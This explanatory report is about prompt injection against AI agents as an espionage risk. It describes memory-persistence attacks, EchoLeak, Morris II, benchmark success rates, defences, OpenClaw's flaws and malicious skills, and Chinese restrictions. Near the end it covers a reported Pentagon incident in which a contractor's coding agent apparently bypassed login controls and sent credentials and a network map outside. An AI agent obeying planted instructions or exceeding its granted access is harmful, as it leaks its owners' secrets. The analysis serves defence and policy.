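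Persistence matters more for espionage than it did in EchoLeak, because an agent that keeps leaking is closer to a recruited source than to a stolen document, which is useful once. In September 2024 a researcher showed that a web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which then applied to every later conversation and leaked data from it. The next month, another demonstration used the memory to make ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new instructions from a page the attacker controlled, so the attacker could change what to steal. Reprompt, an attack on Copilot from January 2026, is the only other case in the paper that achieved this without first installing conventional malware.

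Attackers can also use an injected agent to eavesdrop. In an August 2025 test, a calendar invitation made Google Assistant start covert surveillance through Zoom. In the Morris II experiment of March 2024, an email made an AI mail assistant copy the email's malicious text into outgoing messages, where other people's assistants would read it. An official's agent is likely to trust a message from a real colleague's account.

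### How often do injections work?

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which tests its Claude models before release and publishes the results in reports called system cards. The firm Gray Swan also runs a benchmark in which it attacks agents with prompt injections that have worked before. The figures below appeared in two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and in VentureBeat's coverage of the February 2026 system card.

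| Model and test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 writing code, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, general Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, general Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

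How vulnerable an agent is depends heavily on the kind of work it does. Every attack on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but attackers succeeded in most cases when it used a graphical interface and they could try 200 times. Extra safeguards reduced its failures by only about a quarter.

Newer models do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published on 24 July, reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios testing agents that use a web browser. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, which they can't be because attackers will invent new methods. Anthropic has released newer models since July, so the best current agent may be harder to fool than Opus 5.

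It's risky to compare figures from different tests. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's summary of the June system card, gives a success rate of 2.09 per cent for attacks on Opus 4.8 as a coding agent and 0.41 per cent for Fable 5. The rate for the older Opus 4.6 was zero in a different coding test, but the attackers in this one adapted their attacks to the model, which presumably made the test harder, and had 200 attempts at each scenario. The 0.41 per cent could be the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, which would make Fable 5 very hard to fool. But if it is the share of individual attempts that worked, an attacker with 200 independent tries would have a 56 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

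All these results are for one company's models, which have done unusually well. In the test that Opus 4.5 failed 63 per cent of the time, attacks on competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92 per cent of the time. Officials who read that prompt injection is nearly solved should check which model their agent uses.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, so that one failure tells us nothing about the next. Each attempt then fails with chance 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

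1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1 per cent, the defence stops an average of 99 attacks in 100. The chance that 100 emails all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

In published tests, repeated attacks succeeded less often than this formula predicts. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, so the formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. Gray Swan measured 33.6 per cent and 63 per cent. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer without safeguards, the formula predicts near-certain success within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6 per cent.

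The formula predicts too many successes because some cases are much harder than others. If an attack works 2 per cent of the time on half of all agents and never works on the other half, the average success rate is 1 per cent. After 100 attempts on each agent, the attacker has beaten about 87 per cent of the vulnerable half and none of the rest. That is 43 per cent of all agents, compared with the 63 per cent the formula predicts. Rewording the same trick repeatedly may also fail if the model has learned to recognise it.

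An attacker who learns from his failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts, since his fiftieth attempt should be cleverer than his first. But as David C pointed out, his failures leave traces in the logs, and somebody who reads them may block him.

### One message to a whole ministry

A foreign service can also send one message to many people. Suppose 500 people at a ministry run agents that read their mail. If each agent reads one malicious message, and each message has a 1 per cent chance of hijacking the agent, we should expect about five hijacked agents (500 × 0.01). If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one agent is hijacked is over 99 per cent.

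The average is five even if the outcomes aren't independent, but it can then be very misleading. If all 500 people use the same product with the same settings, a message that fools one agent will probably fool most of the others. In the extreme case, there is a 99 per cent chance that the attack fails completely and a 1 per cent chance that it succeeds against all 500. The average is still five, but the ministry's security officer would be wrong to prepare for about five compromised agents when the real risk is 500 at once.

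EchoLeak was closer to that extreme. The same filters protected every Copilot customer, so an email that got past them in one company could get past them in another. An attacker can also buy the product and practise on his own account until a message works, without anyone at the ministry seeing the failures. He then sends only that message, and its chance of success may be far higher than the average in any benchmark. A mixture of products would make this harder, but the ministry would have more products to check and repair, whereas Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak protected every customer at once.

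### Lower odds or fixed limits

Defences differ in whether they make a successful injection rarer or limit what it can do. Brodt and colleagues assess about twenty of them, including what each costs the user. These are six of the main ones:

| Defence | What an injected instruction can still do | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Anything the agent can do, but less often | Almost none |
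| Filtering suspicious text | The same, whenever the filter misses it | Almost none |
| Asking the owner to confirm | Whatever the owner approves by mistake | Extra steps |
| Fixing a plan before the agent reads outside text | Change the details of planned steps, but not add new tools | The agent adapts less well |
| Using separate models for the user's orders and for outside text | Much less, because the text cannot reach the controlling model as an order | Conversation becomes much less flexible |
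| Running actions in a sealed environment | Damage only what is inside | Many tasks become impossible |

The paper classes only the last two defences as outright prevention, and rates both as greatly reducing the assistant's usefulness. The defences that users don't notice and that barely affect usefulness only lower the odds of a successful attack.

Fixing the agent's plan in advance would stop some attacks completely. If the adviser asks for a summary of her mail, the plan contains no step for sending anything, and a hidden passage can't add one. But it wouldn't have protected her from the conference invitation. She had asked her agent to deal with invitations, so the plan already included checking her calendar and writing a reply, and the attacker only had to influence what the reply said.

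Bhattarai and Vu (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that high-stakes work needs fixed limits. Their main concern is scientific research. Like David C, they start from the fact that a model receives instructions and outside text in one stream. They conclude that neither training nor a second AI system reading the same text can guarantee that an attacker will never fool the model.

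This argument about guarantees is sound, but it shows only that some text has a chance above zero of fooling the model. That chance might be one in five or one in a billion, and one in a billion would be good enough for most people, so the test results still matter. Someone targeted by an intelligence service has more reason than most to want a guarantee, because she faces people who will spend months looking for text that works.

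In this design, the model can only propose actions, and only from a fixed list. A small conventional program, with no language model in it, checks each proposal against the rules and allows or refuses it. Data also carries a label such as "untrusted", "internal" or "confidential", and the program refuses to move anything to a place with a lower label. In EchoLeak, Copilot's answer would have kept the label of the internal files it drew on, and the program would have blocked any request that carried part of that answer to an outside address, however the email was worded.

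But this guarantee holds only if the program checks every route and the rules are right. Microsoft's list of approved sites was also a fixed limit outside the model, but an attacker could bypass it through the Teams service. Salesforce's list included a web address that anyone could buy. An advantage of fixed limits is that engineers can close such a hole permanently, but only after they find it.

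A rule can also check for the wrong thing. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) tested a safety system that combined fixed rules with a language model. The system caught all 176 harmful scenarios in a benchmark of requests for obvious crimes, with no false alarms. But it stopped four of 27 prompt-injection tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, office work and chat. The fixed rules alone stopped one.

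Agents routinely pay bills and send emails, so the system could not recognise the attack from the action alone. It would also have needed information about whom the user meant to pay. Zhang and Jiang estimate that a system given the user's goal could stop 40 to 60 per cent of these attacks. Their results were much better on 300 scenarios they wrote themselves, where additional fixed checks raised detection from 75 to 85 per cent. However, they wrote those scenarios after tuning their system, and the same checks did not improve detection on AgentDojo.

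The most dependable limits are therefore blunt ones that don't require guessing the user's intentions. One is the rule David C passed on, which reduces an agent's privileges while it handles a stranger's text. It would have stopped both EchoLeak and the theft of the adviser's itinerary, because Copilot could not have opened internal files while reading the attacker's email. But Copilot also could not have compared a supplier's email with the contract on file, which is the sort of job people buy it for.

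## OpenClaw, and China's restrictions on it in state offices

OpenClaw, the free agent that Moonshot turned into Kimi Claw, normally runs on its owner's computer. A flaw in OpenClaw remains until the owner installs an update, whereas Microsoft could fix Copilot for everyone at once. OpenClaw can also do much more than Copilot could in 2025, including running commands and sending messages. In March 2026, when OpenClaw was a craze in China, state agencies, state-owned companies and banks there began telling staff to keep it off their office computers.

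### From a weekend project to 3 million users

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had founded a PDF software company, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It was a weekend project that let people control a computer by sending it WhatsApp messages from their phones. The name played on Claude, the Anthropic model the program first used. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, Steinberger renamed the program Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later, according to Li and colleagues.

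Within four days of its last name change, OpenClaw had gained 60,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and use stars to bookmark projects they like. By 3 March it had more than 250,000, the most of any software project on the site. Stars don't show that anyone uses a program, but Li and colleagues also report more than 3 million monthly users in late April. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, and the project announced plans for a foundation to look after it.

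Much of the growth in March came from China, where traffic to the project rose about fifteenfold in a month. Chinese users call the program "lobster", after its logo, and talk of "raising" one. On 6 March nearly 1,000 people queued at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install it, according to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026).

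### What it can do on a computer

OpenClaw runs continuously in the background with the full permissions of its owner's user account, so it can run commands and open, change or delete any file that the owner can. The owner usually gives it orders through a messaging app. A component called the gateway receives each message and checks that the sender is allowed to give the agent orders. The agent can also act on a schedule, so it may be working when nobody has asked it for anything.

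OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files. One describes the agent's personality and rules, another holds what it has learned, and the program gives both to the language model each time it starts. Anyone who adds a sentence to either file can therefore give the agent an instruction that persists across restarts. It also stores the keys to its owner's other services unencrypted in a settings file.

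Owners extend the agent with skills. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains that a skill is mostly a written description of how to reach a goal, rather than a fixed procedure. The model chooses which tools to use as it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different occasions. An owner who reads a skill before installing it still can't be sure what the agent will do with it. Some skills also include their own programs.

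OpenClaw can ask for permission before it runs a command, but its owner can choose "allow always" for a whole type of action. According to Li and colleagues, Microsoft's security researchers found that most users do. One flaw let an attacker swap the contents of a command after the owner had permanently approved it.

### A web page that could take over the agent

The best-known flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, meant that a malicious web page could steal the digital key that controls the agent and give an attacker full control. The owner only had to visit the page while OpenClaw was running. The gateway trusted any connection from the computer it was running on, on the assumption that only the owner could make one, but a web page in the owner's browser can make one too. The flaw, which scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, didn't depend on fooling a language model.

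Version 2026.1.29, released at the end of January, fixed the problem, but many people evidently didn't install it. In March, Western Australia's government security centre (WASOC) was still warning that malicious websites could hijack older versions. WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) told administrators to update and added that the centre had received no reports of anyone exploiting the problem on the state's networks.

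Many owners had also left the gateway open to the whole internet, often by mistake. According to Li and colleagues, public reports in late March said that more than 500,000 copies were reachable from outside, and attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 of them through known flaws. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's notice to staff and students, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, gives a figure of more than 340,000 and attributes the exposure to older versions, which accepted connections from anywhere by default. Nobody seems to know how many of the reachable copies attackers actually entered.

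国家工业信息安全发展研究中心 (2026), a Chinese state research centre for industrial information security, put the number of flaws in OpenClaw at more than 80 in March. By May the count was over 100, including five critical ones, according to Pirch and colleagues. Because so many researchers were examining OpenClaw, they would have found more flaws in it than in an obscure program of the same quality.

### Malicious skills and fake installers

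In February 2026 the security company Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and found that 341, or about 12 per cent, were malicious. The antivirus company Bitdefender later found more than 824 malicious skills among over 10,700, or about 8 per cent. The total eventually reached 1,184, including 354 published by a single account. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could upload a skill.

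Li and colleagues describe how some of these skills worked. The largest group showed the owner a fake error message and a command that supposedly fixed it. The command installed Atomic Stealer, which collects browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Another skill looked like a weather assistant and copied the keys that OpenClaw stores unencrypted. The people behind these skills were probably after money, but the password to an official's mailbox is just as useful to a spy, who could buy it from them.

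Some victims got the malware without installing OpenClaw. The security company Huntress told The Hacker News that criminals had put fake installers on GitHub, and that one became the top suggestion in Bing's AI search results for people looking for OpenClaw on Windows. In China, many people paid strangers to install the program for them. Shanghai Jian Qiao University warned that these strangers could steal the owner's keys or leave a hidden way back into the computer.

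OpenClaw is also vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection, and the messaging apps it uses can leak stolen data through link previews. When a message contains a link, Telegram and Discord request the linked page to make a small preview. The security company PromptArmor found that planted text could make the agent put private data into a web address and include that address in its reply to the owner. The app then requested the page, which sent the data to whoever ran the site, even if the owner never clicked the link. The picture in EchoLeak worked in much the same way.

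### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents. They ran each agent on a simulated computer, restored it to the same starting state before every test, and mostly kept the recommended default settings. They monitored the operating system to see whether an attack had changed a file or sent data, rather than relying on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

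| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The original program | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted environment | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | A new version built around security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | A much smaller program | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The researchers' attacks on OpenClaw let them collect stored credentials, change the agent's code, rewrite its memory and tamper with logs that might have exposed the attacks. All four agents let an attacker read another user's conversations and send messages to recipients the attacker chose.

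The attackers began with either a malicious skill installed on the agent or the ability to send it messages it would accept, so the results show how much an attacker can do with that access, not how often attackers gain it. ClawHub's record suggests that getting a malicious skill installed was a realistic starting point. But the attacks in which one user spies on another matter much less for an agent that only its owner talks to.

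The researchers mainly used one of Alibaba's open Qwen models. When they repeated the tests on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most of the attacks still worked, sometimes after a change of wording. A better model would therefore probably not have protected OpenClaw, because most of these weaknesses are in the software around the model. Fixed limits helped more. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw itself in a restricted environment, which stopped attackers from harvesting credentials, changing the program's code and editing its configuration.

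### What OpenClaw has fixed

OpenClaw's developers have fixed the takeover flaw, closed several other attack routes that researchers reported in March, and tightened the gateway's checks on who is connecting. ClawHub began screening skills for malware and letting users report suspicious ones.

These repairs reduce the risk for owners who keep the program up to date. But malware screening can miss skills that do harm through instructions in plain English, because a virus scanner looks for harmful code, and a sentence telling the agent to send its owner's files somewhere contains none. Li and colleagues also argue that patches don't change the basic design, in which the model that reads strangers' text sits in the same program as the tools that act on the computer, with no barrier between them.

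Colin Shea-Blymyer, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) that developers can work hard on individual flaws but can't easily remove the danger of an agent that acts on its own, because people want it for that autonomy.

### What Chinese authorities published

Chinese officials had been warning about OpenClaw for about a month before anyone reported a ban. On 5 February the industry ministry said badly configured copies were highly vulnerable to attacks and leaks. In early March an account linked to the National Administration of State Secrets Protection urged government agencies to use extreme caution, according to Global Times. This was the published warning aimed most directly at state offices, and it didn't include an instruction to remove the program.

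On 10 March CNCERT, the national emergency response centre for computer security, published its own advisory. It named four risks, which CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, lists in English:

- a web page with hidden instructions makes the agent leak keys or other secrets;
- the agent misunderstands an order and deletes mail or important business data;
- a malicious skill steals keys or installs a back door;
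- an attacker uses a known flaw to take over the system.

CNCERT named finance and energy as sectors where an attack could expose trade secrets or disrupt entire systems. It told users to isolate the agent, keep its gateway off the public internet and install the program's own updates promptly, but to switch off automatic updates for skills. The advice on skills makes sense because an update could make a harmless skill malicious.

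The industry ministry's platform for reporting software flaws then issued "six dos and six don'ts", which People's Daily printed in full in *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026). For offices, the platform forbids *unapproved* OpenClaw agents on internal networks and calls for approved ones to run on a separate part of the network, with as few permissions as possible and complete logs. It also advises party and government bodies, companies and individuals to protect themselves with antivirus software and other security tools. The advice to government bodies suggests that the ministry believed at least some of them could use OpenClaw.

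Some of the don'ts would leave little for an agent to do. One is not to visit unfamiliar websites, click on strange links or read untrusted documents. An agent that followed this rule would never read a stranger's hidden instructions, but it also couldn't sort an inbox.

Guidelines that CNCERT and an industry association issued on 22 March are even stricter for individuals. The guidelines advise them to run OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, avoid installing it on everyday work computers, and keep sensitive personal data away from it (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). The research centre for industrial security told factories that, as a rule, they should not give the program system-level permissions, and forbade them to connect it directly to the networks that control machinery.

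The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, published a safety manual for users on 17 March. According to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026), the manual advises users to grant few permissions, encrypt sensitive data, isolate the agent and check its logs. CNCERT's advice is similar.

### What unnamed sources reported

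Journalists learned of the actual restrictions from unnamed sources. Bloomberg first reported them on 11 March, in a report that ThePrint republished as *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026). Bloomberg said that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices in recent days warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Several had told staff who already had it to notify their superiors, who would check it and possibly remove it.

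Reuters could not immediately verify this (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). It later found two sources of its own. One said that regulators had told staff at state-owned companies not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other worked at a government agency that had warned staff about the risks and advised against installing it, but had not banned it.

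The evidence is much better for some of these measures than for others:

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No unapproved agents on internal networks | Published by the industry ministry's platform (People's Daily) |
| Individuals should avoid everyday work computers | Published by CNCERT (Cui) |
| Staff should not install OpenClaw on office devices | Unnamed sources of both Bloomberg and Reuters |
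| Staff must report existing installations | Unnamed sources of Bloomberg (ThePrint) |
| The limits cover some personal phones or devices | Unnamed sources of Bloomberg and one of Reuters |
| The ban covers the families of military personnel | One unnamed source of Bloomberg (ThePrint) |

The industry ministry and the body that supervises state-owned companies did not answer either news agency's questions. Several outlets repeated the claim about military families, but all seem to have taken it from the same Bloomberg article, so their reports add no further evidence.

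If the claim is true, somebody in China had noticed a gap in the Pentagon's 2018 order on location data, which never applied to soldiers' families. A soldier may keep agents off his own phone but still text his wife about when his unit is leaving, and her agent reads her messages. The army would find a ban that covers families very hard to enforce, since it doesn't manage the wife's phone and would presumably have to rely on the soldier to report her.

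The restriction on personal phones also has limits. Bloomberg's sources described a ban on installing OpenClaw on phones that use the employer's network. But OpenClaw usually runs on a computer, and the phone only sends it messages. An official could leave his agent running at home and send it instructions from the office over mobile data, without using his employer's network.

The duty to report installations is probably the most useful of these measures. An agency that only bans a program doesn't find out which staff already have it, and some of their copies may have been leaking data for weeks. Whether staff came forward would depend on how those who did were treated, and none of the published accounts mention penalties or an amnesty.

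### Why some called it a ban and others advice

Some reports called the restrictions a "ban" and others a "warning", largely because the notices differed. Some workplaces barred staff from installing OpenClaw, others required prior approval, and the agency of Reuters' second source only gave advice. Reuters said it was unclear how widespread the ban was.

Coverage then made the measures sound more uniform than they were. Tom's Hardware ran the headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, but the article's first sentence says the government had "warned" agencies and state companies. Months later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* states simply that OpenClaw "was banned in several schools and for state-owned enterprises".

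On the available evidence, some Chinese state employers banned OpenClaw on office devices, others restricted or discouraged it, and the central government published no general ban. Employees may notice little difference between a ban, a restriction and advice. A rule requiring approval has the same effect as a ban if nobody ever grants it, and staff who have to tell a superior about an installation may treat advice as an order.

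### Subsidies for the same program

While state employers were restricting OpenClaw, Chinese cities were offering money to companies that built on it. Shenzhen's Longgang district published a draft plan with awards of up to 2 million yuan, about $290,000, for developers who contribute key code. Districts in Shenzhen and Wuxi proposed packages that included free housing, rent-free offices and subsidies of up to $720,000, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns*. Hefei also announced support, according to *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (Qi, 2026), a commentary in the state's science newspaper.

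Local governments presented these subsidies as their contribution to "AI plus", Beijing's plan to spread AI through the economy. The subsidies don't necessarily contradict the restrictions, because a city can pay a start-up to build an agent for restaurants and still not want one in its tax office. Officials also answer for different things, since a district leader can take credit for new companies, while the head of security at a state bank will take the blame for a leak.

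The conflict is harder to explain away where local governments used OpenClaw themselves. Three days before the Bloomberg story, the state-owned Southern Daily reported that Futian, another district of Shenzhen, had built an agent for civil servants' work on top of OpenClaw. A research centre under Shenzhen's health commission had just held an OpenClaw training session that thousands attended. Reuters said it was unclear whether the restrictions would end such government projects.

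The word "unapproved" in the industry ministry's rule leaves room for exceptions. An agent that a district government commissioned, tested and ran on an isolated network could satisfy the rule, unlike a copy that a clerk downloaded on their own. Nobody has reported whether Futian's agent met those conditions or stayed in use after the notices.

The speed at which agents spread may explain part of the confusion. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually react extraordinarily fast to new technology, but that agents were spreading even faster, according to Tom's Hardware.

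### Switching to Chinese versions

The official warnings were mostly about how OpenClaw works, according to Bloomberg. CNCERT's four risks would apply equally to a Chinese program. But the warnings pushed many users towards Chinese versions, which people saw as safer or better controlled, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and MiniMax were among the companies offering them.

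A domestic version of OpenClaw keeps officials' files away from American operators if a Chinese company also supplies the language model, but the company may make mistakes of its own, so buying from a domestic supplier is little guarantee of security. Qihoo 360, one of China's best-known security companies, shipped its OpenClaw-based assistant with a private encryption key inside the installation package. Anyone who extracted the key could intercept and alter users' communications, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026).

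Other users gave up on the program. Sellers on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace, offered to remove OpenClaw for about 299 yuan ($44), and some promised to clear out leftover viruses too. The Online Citizen quotes one wry comment: "Loading lobsters costs 599, unloading them costs 299". The listings show that sellers expected demand, but not how many people paid for removal, or whether they wanted it because of the official warnings or because they were bored with the program. Hiring a stranger to remove an agent carries the same danger as hiring one to install it, since the stranger has access to the owner's computer.

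### Developments since March

In March, a Chinese state research academy said it would start trying out standards for how trustworthy agents are. CNCERT published another advisory on the secure use of OpenClaw on 17 April (Digital Policy Alert, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment*, 2026).

On 8 May China's internet regulator, economic planning commission and industry ministry jointly issued national guidelines on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as part of "AI plus" and as meant to both promote and regulate the technology. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes them as the first sign that Beijing is treating agents as a separate subject for regulation, whereas earlier rules had concentrated on chatbots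 and their underlying models.

The guidelines suggest that Beijing wanted to control OpenClaw and never meant to keep agents out of the economy. Chinese authorities have not published how many installations staff reported, how many they removed or whether the restrictions in the March notices still apply, so it's impossible to say if the measures made state offices safer.

*关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, shows one way an employer could tolerate OpenClaw while limiting its risks. It explains how to check whether a copy is open to the campus network, and tells users to run the program from an account with few privileges, replace any keys it has stored, and never let it handle university passwords or classified research data. The university evidently expected some of its people to keep using OpenClaw and thought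 a list of precautions would help more than ignoring that use.

### Other governments mostly gave advice

Several other governments warned about OpenClaw without banning it. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, passed on the Chinese warning in *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026). Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a statement about the wide permissions that such agents request, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong relayed it to its members in *Beware of Agentic AI Security Risks*. Western Australia told its administrators to update OpenClaw. In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore advised individuals not to install the open-source version on devices containing sensitive data.

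Singapore also published a case study on how to use the program well. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from IMDA, the government's media and technology regulator, applies the country's voluntary framework for agents to OpenClaw and describes uses such as answering customers' enquiries. China's approach was similar in practice, with different government offices warning about the program and encouraging its use. The main difference is that Chinese state employers also reportedly told their staff to keep the program off office devices.

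Microsoft's advice to companies is closer to the Chinese restrictions. Its security researchers recommended running OpenClaw on a dedicated virtual machine and not using it with main work or personal accounts, according to Li and colleagues. A company that enforced this would keep OpenClaw off ordinary office laptops. Ben Seri, co-founder of the security company Zafran, told Goldman in February that he expected large companies to adopt the program much more slowly than individuals.

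Section 1532 of the US defence act bars DeepSeek from Pentagon systems. It would probably apply to OpenClaw only if the owner connected it to a model from China or another listed country. A Pentagon employee who used OpenClaw with an American model could still violate the instruction on personal devices and unapproved apps, as Hegseth did.

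## A contractor's personal agent on a Pentagon network

Something like this may already have happened with a different agent. On 29 October 2026, Vittoria Elliott reported in WIRED that someone working for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to WIRED's unnamed sources, the agent ran on a Defense Department network for two months and appears to have sent login credentials and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an investigation found the allegations without merit. The department refuses to comment. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the data.

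### What the sources described

WIRED's sources place the incident earlier in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) and Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, summarise their account:

1. The contractor worked on a central system that several intelligence agencies use. The coding environment ran on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information.
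2. The contractor gave the agent their own login so that it could write code and start cloud servers. This gave the agent administrative access and let it get around the security controls of the normal login process.
3. The agent wrote code and saved it into the system on the contractor's behalf.
4. It also needed the internet for its work. While using it, the agent appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, some passwords and a map of NIPRNet to a third-party website.
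5. After two months somebody identified the agent and patched the vulnerability.

WIRED did not name the website, to avoid exposing the system further, but reported that the US standards institute, NIST, had given it a high-risk warning. The site had a flaw through which hackers might feed a coding agent their own instructions and steal credentials. That would be a prompt injection, but there is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw in this case, according to 商傳媒's *埃森哲承包商涉國防部資安漏洞 個人AI工具傳敏感資料* (2026), a Taiwanese summary. The agent could also have sent the credentials without an attacker's involvement, for instance because an outside tool requested a login and the agent had one.

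### What Accenture and the Pentagon replied

Accenture told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", and that it had met all its legal and contractual obligations. The Defense Department said it does not comment on the status of its networks or systems. Anthropic pointed to its usage policy, which forbids customers from bypassing security controls without authorisation.

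Accenture's denial is firm but vague. The company did not say who investigated or which of the claims were wrong. Bot Mutiny reports that when WIRED pressed Accenture, the company also did not dispute that there had been something one could call an incident. The department's answer is not evidence either way, since the department would presumably say the same about a false report.

Everything about the agent's behaviour comes from people WIRED did not name, as does the claim that Accenture at first failed to tell the government. WIRED wrote only that the agent "appears" to have sent the data. Later articles in English and Chinese retell WIRED's story, so they don't confirm it.

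One source called the incident "100 percent a national security threat" that could cause irreparable harm. But according to ifeng's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary, a source also said it was unclear what happened to the information after the agent sent it, or whether the outside service still had it. If the account is accurate, the exposure was serious, but the harm is still hypothetical.

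### NIPRNet and the classified networks

NIPRNet stands for Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network. Pentagon staff and contractors use it for email and web browsing. It connects to the internet, though with heavy security.

The system in WIRED's report held controlled unclassified information (CUI), which does not qualify as classified but which a law, regulation or government-wide policy still requires people to protect. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify information if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. They mark it Confidential if they expect damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

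This is a very broad category. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists personal details, export-controlled technical data and some financial records as common examples. WIRED's examples are more alarming and include nuclear submarine propulsion and weaknesses that chemical or biological terrorists could exploit. Nobody has said which kinds this system held, so we can infer little from the label alone about how bad a leak would be.

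Classified information belongs on other networks, mainly SIPRNet, for material up to Secret, and JWICS, for Top Secret intelligence. Both are air-gapped, meaning they have no physical connection to the internet. An agent that needed the internet could not have run on them in the way WIRED's sources describe.

WIRED did not report that the agent or any hacker had reached a classified network. The experts it interviewed were worried about what an intruder might do next. But a reader could assume that the agent was on a network holding top-secret information, because intelligence agencies use the system and the headlines are easy to misread. WIRED's headline mentions "a Secure Pentagon System", and ifeng's describes a banned AI running in "the US military's network".

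### Secrets made of unclassified documents

One worry is aggregation, in which pieces of information that seem harmless separately become sensitive when combined. Anonymous jogging routes, for example, revealed the locations of military bases when they were mapped together. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, gave WIRED an example involving two documents. One shows where the government keeps a dangerous material, and the other describes weak points in storage facilities. Each may be unclassified, but somebody who has both knows where to break in.

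American classification rules account for this. The 2009 executive order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that no single item reveals and that meets the usual test for secrecy. The Pentagon's instruction on CUI, reproduced in Easy IT Guys' *What is CUI?*, says defence contracts must require contractors to watch for and report collections of CUI that might have become classified.

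Not every specialist accepts the idea. Quist argues in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, first published as an article in 1992, that simply gathering unclassified facts should never create a secret. In Quist's view, an adversary who can get each fact can also compile them, so classifying the collection protects nothing. If the compilation is dangerous, officials should have classified at least one of the facts in it. Quist also mentions a puzzle about missile silos. If the location of one silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret, it is unclear whether a list of 23 or 499 silos would be secret.

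The puzzle shows that a contractor would struggle to obey the Pentagon's instruction, because nobody can say exactly when a folder becomes too full. But Quist's main argument doesn't work well for CUI, because it assumes that an adversary can already get the pieces, and the government keeps CUI from the public. Collecting the pieces is the hard part for a foreign service, and a login to a central system that several agencies use would make that much easier.

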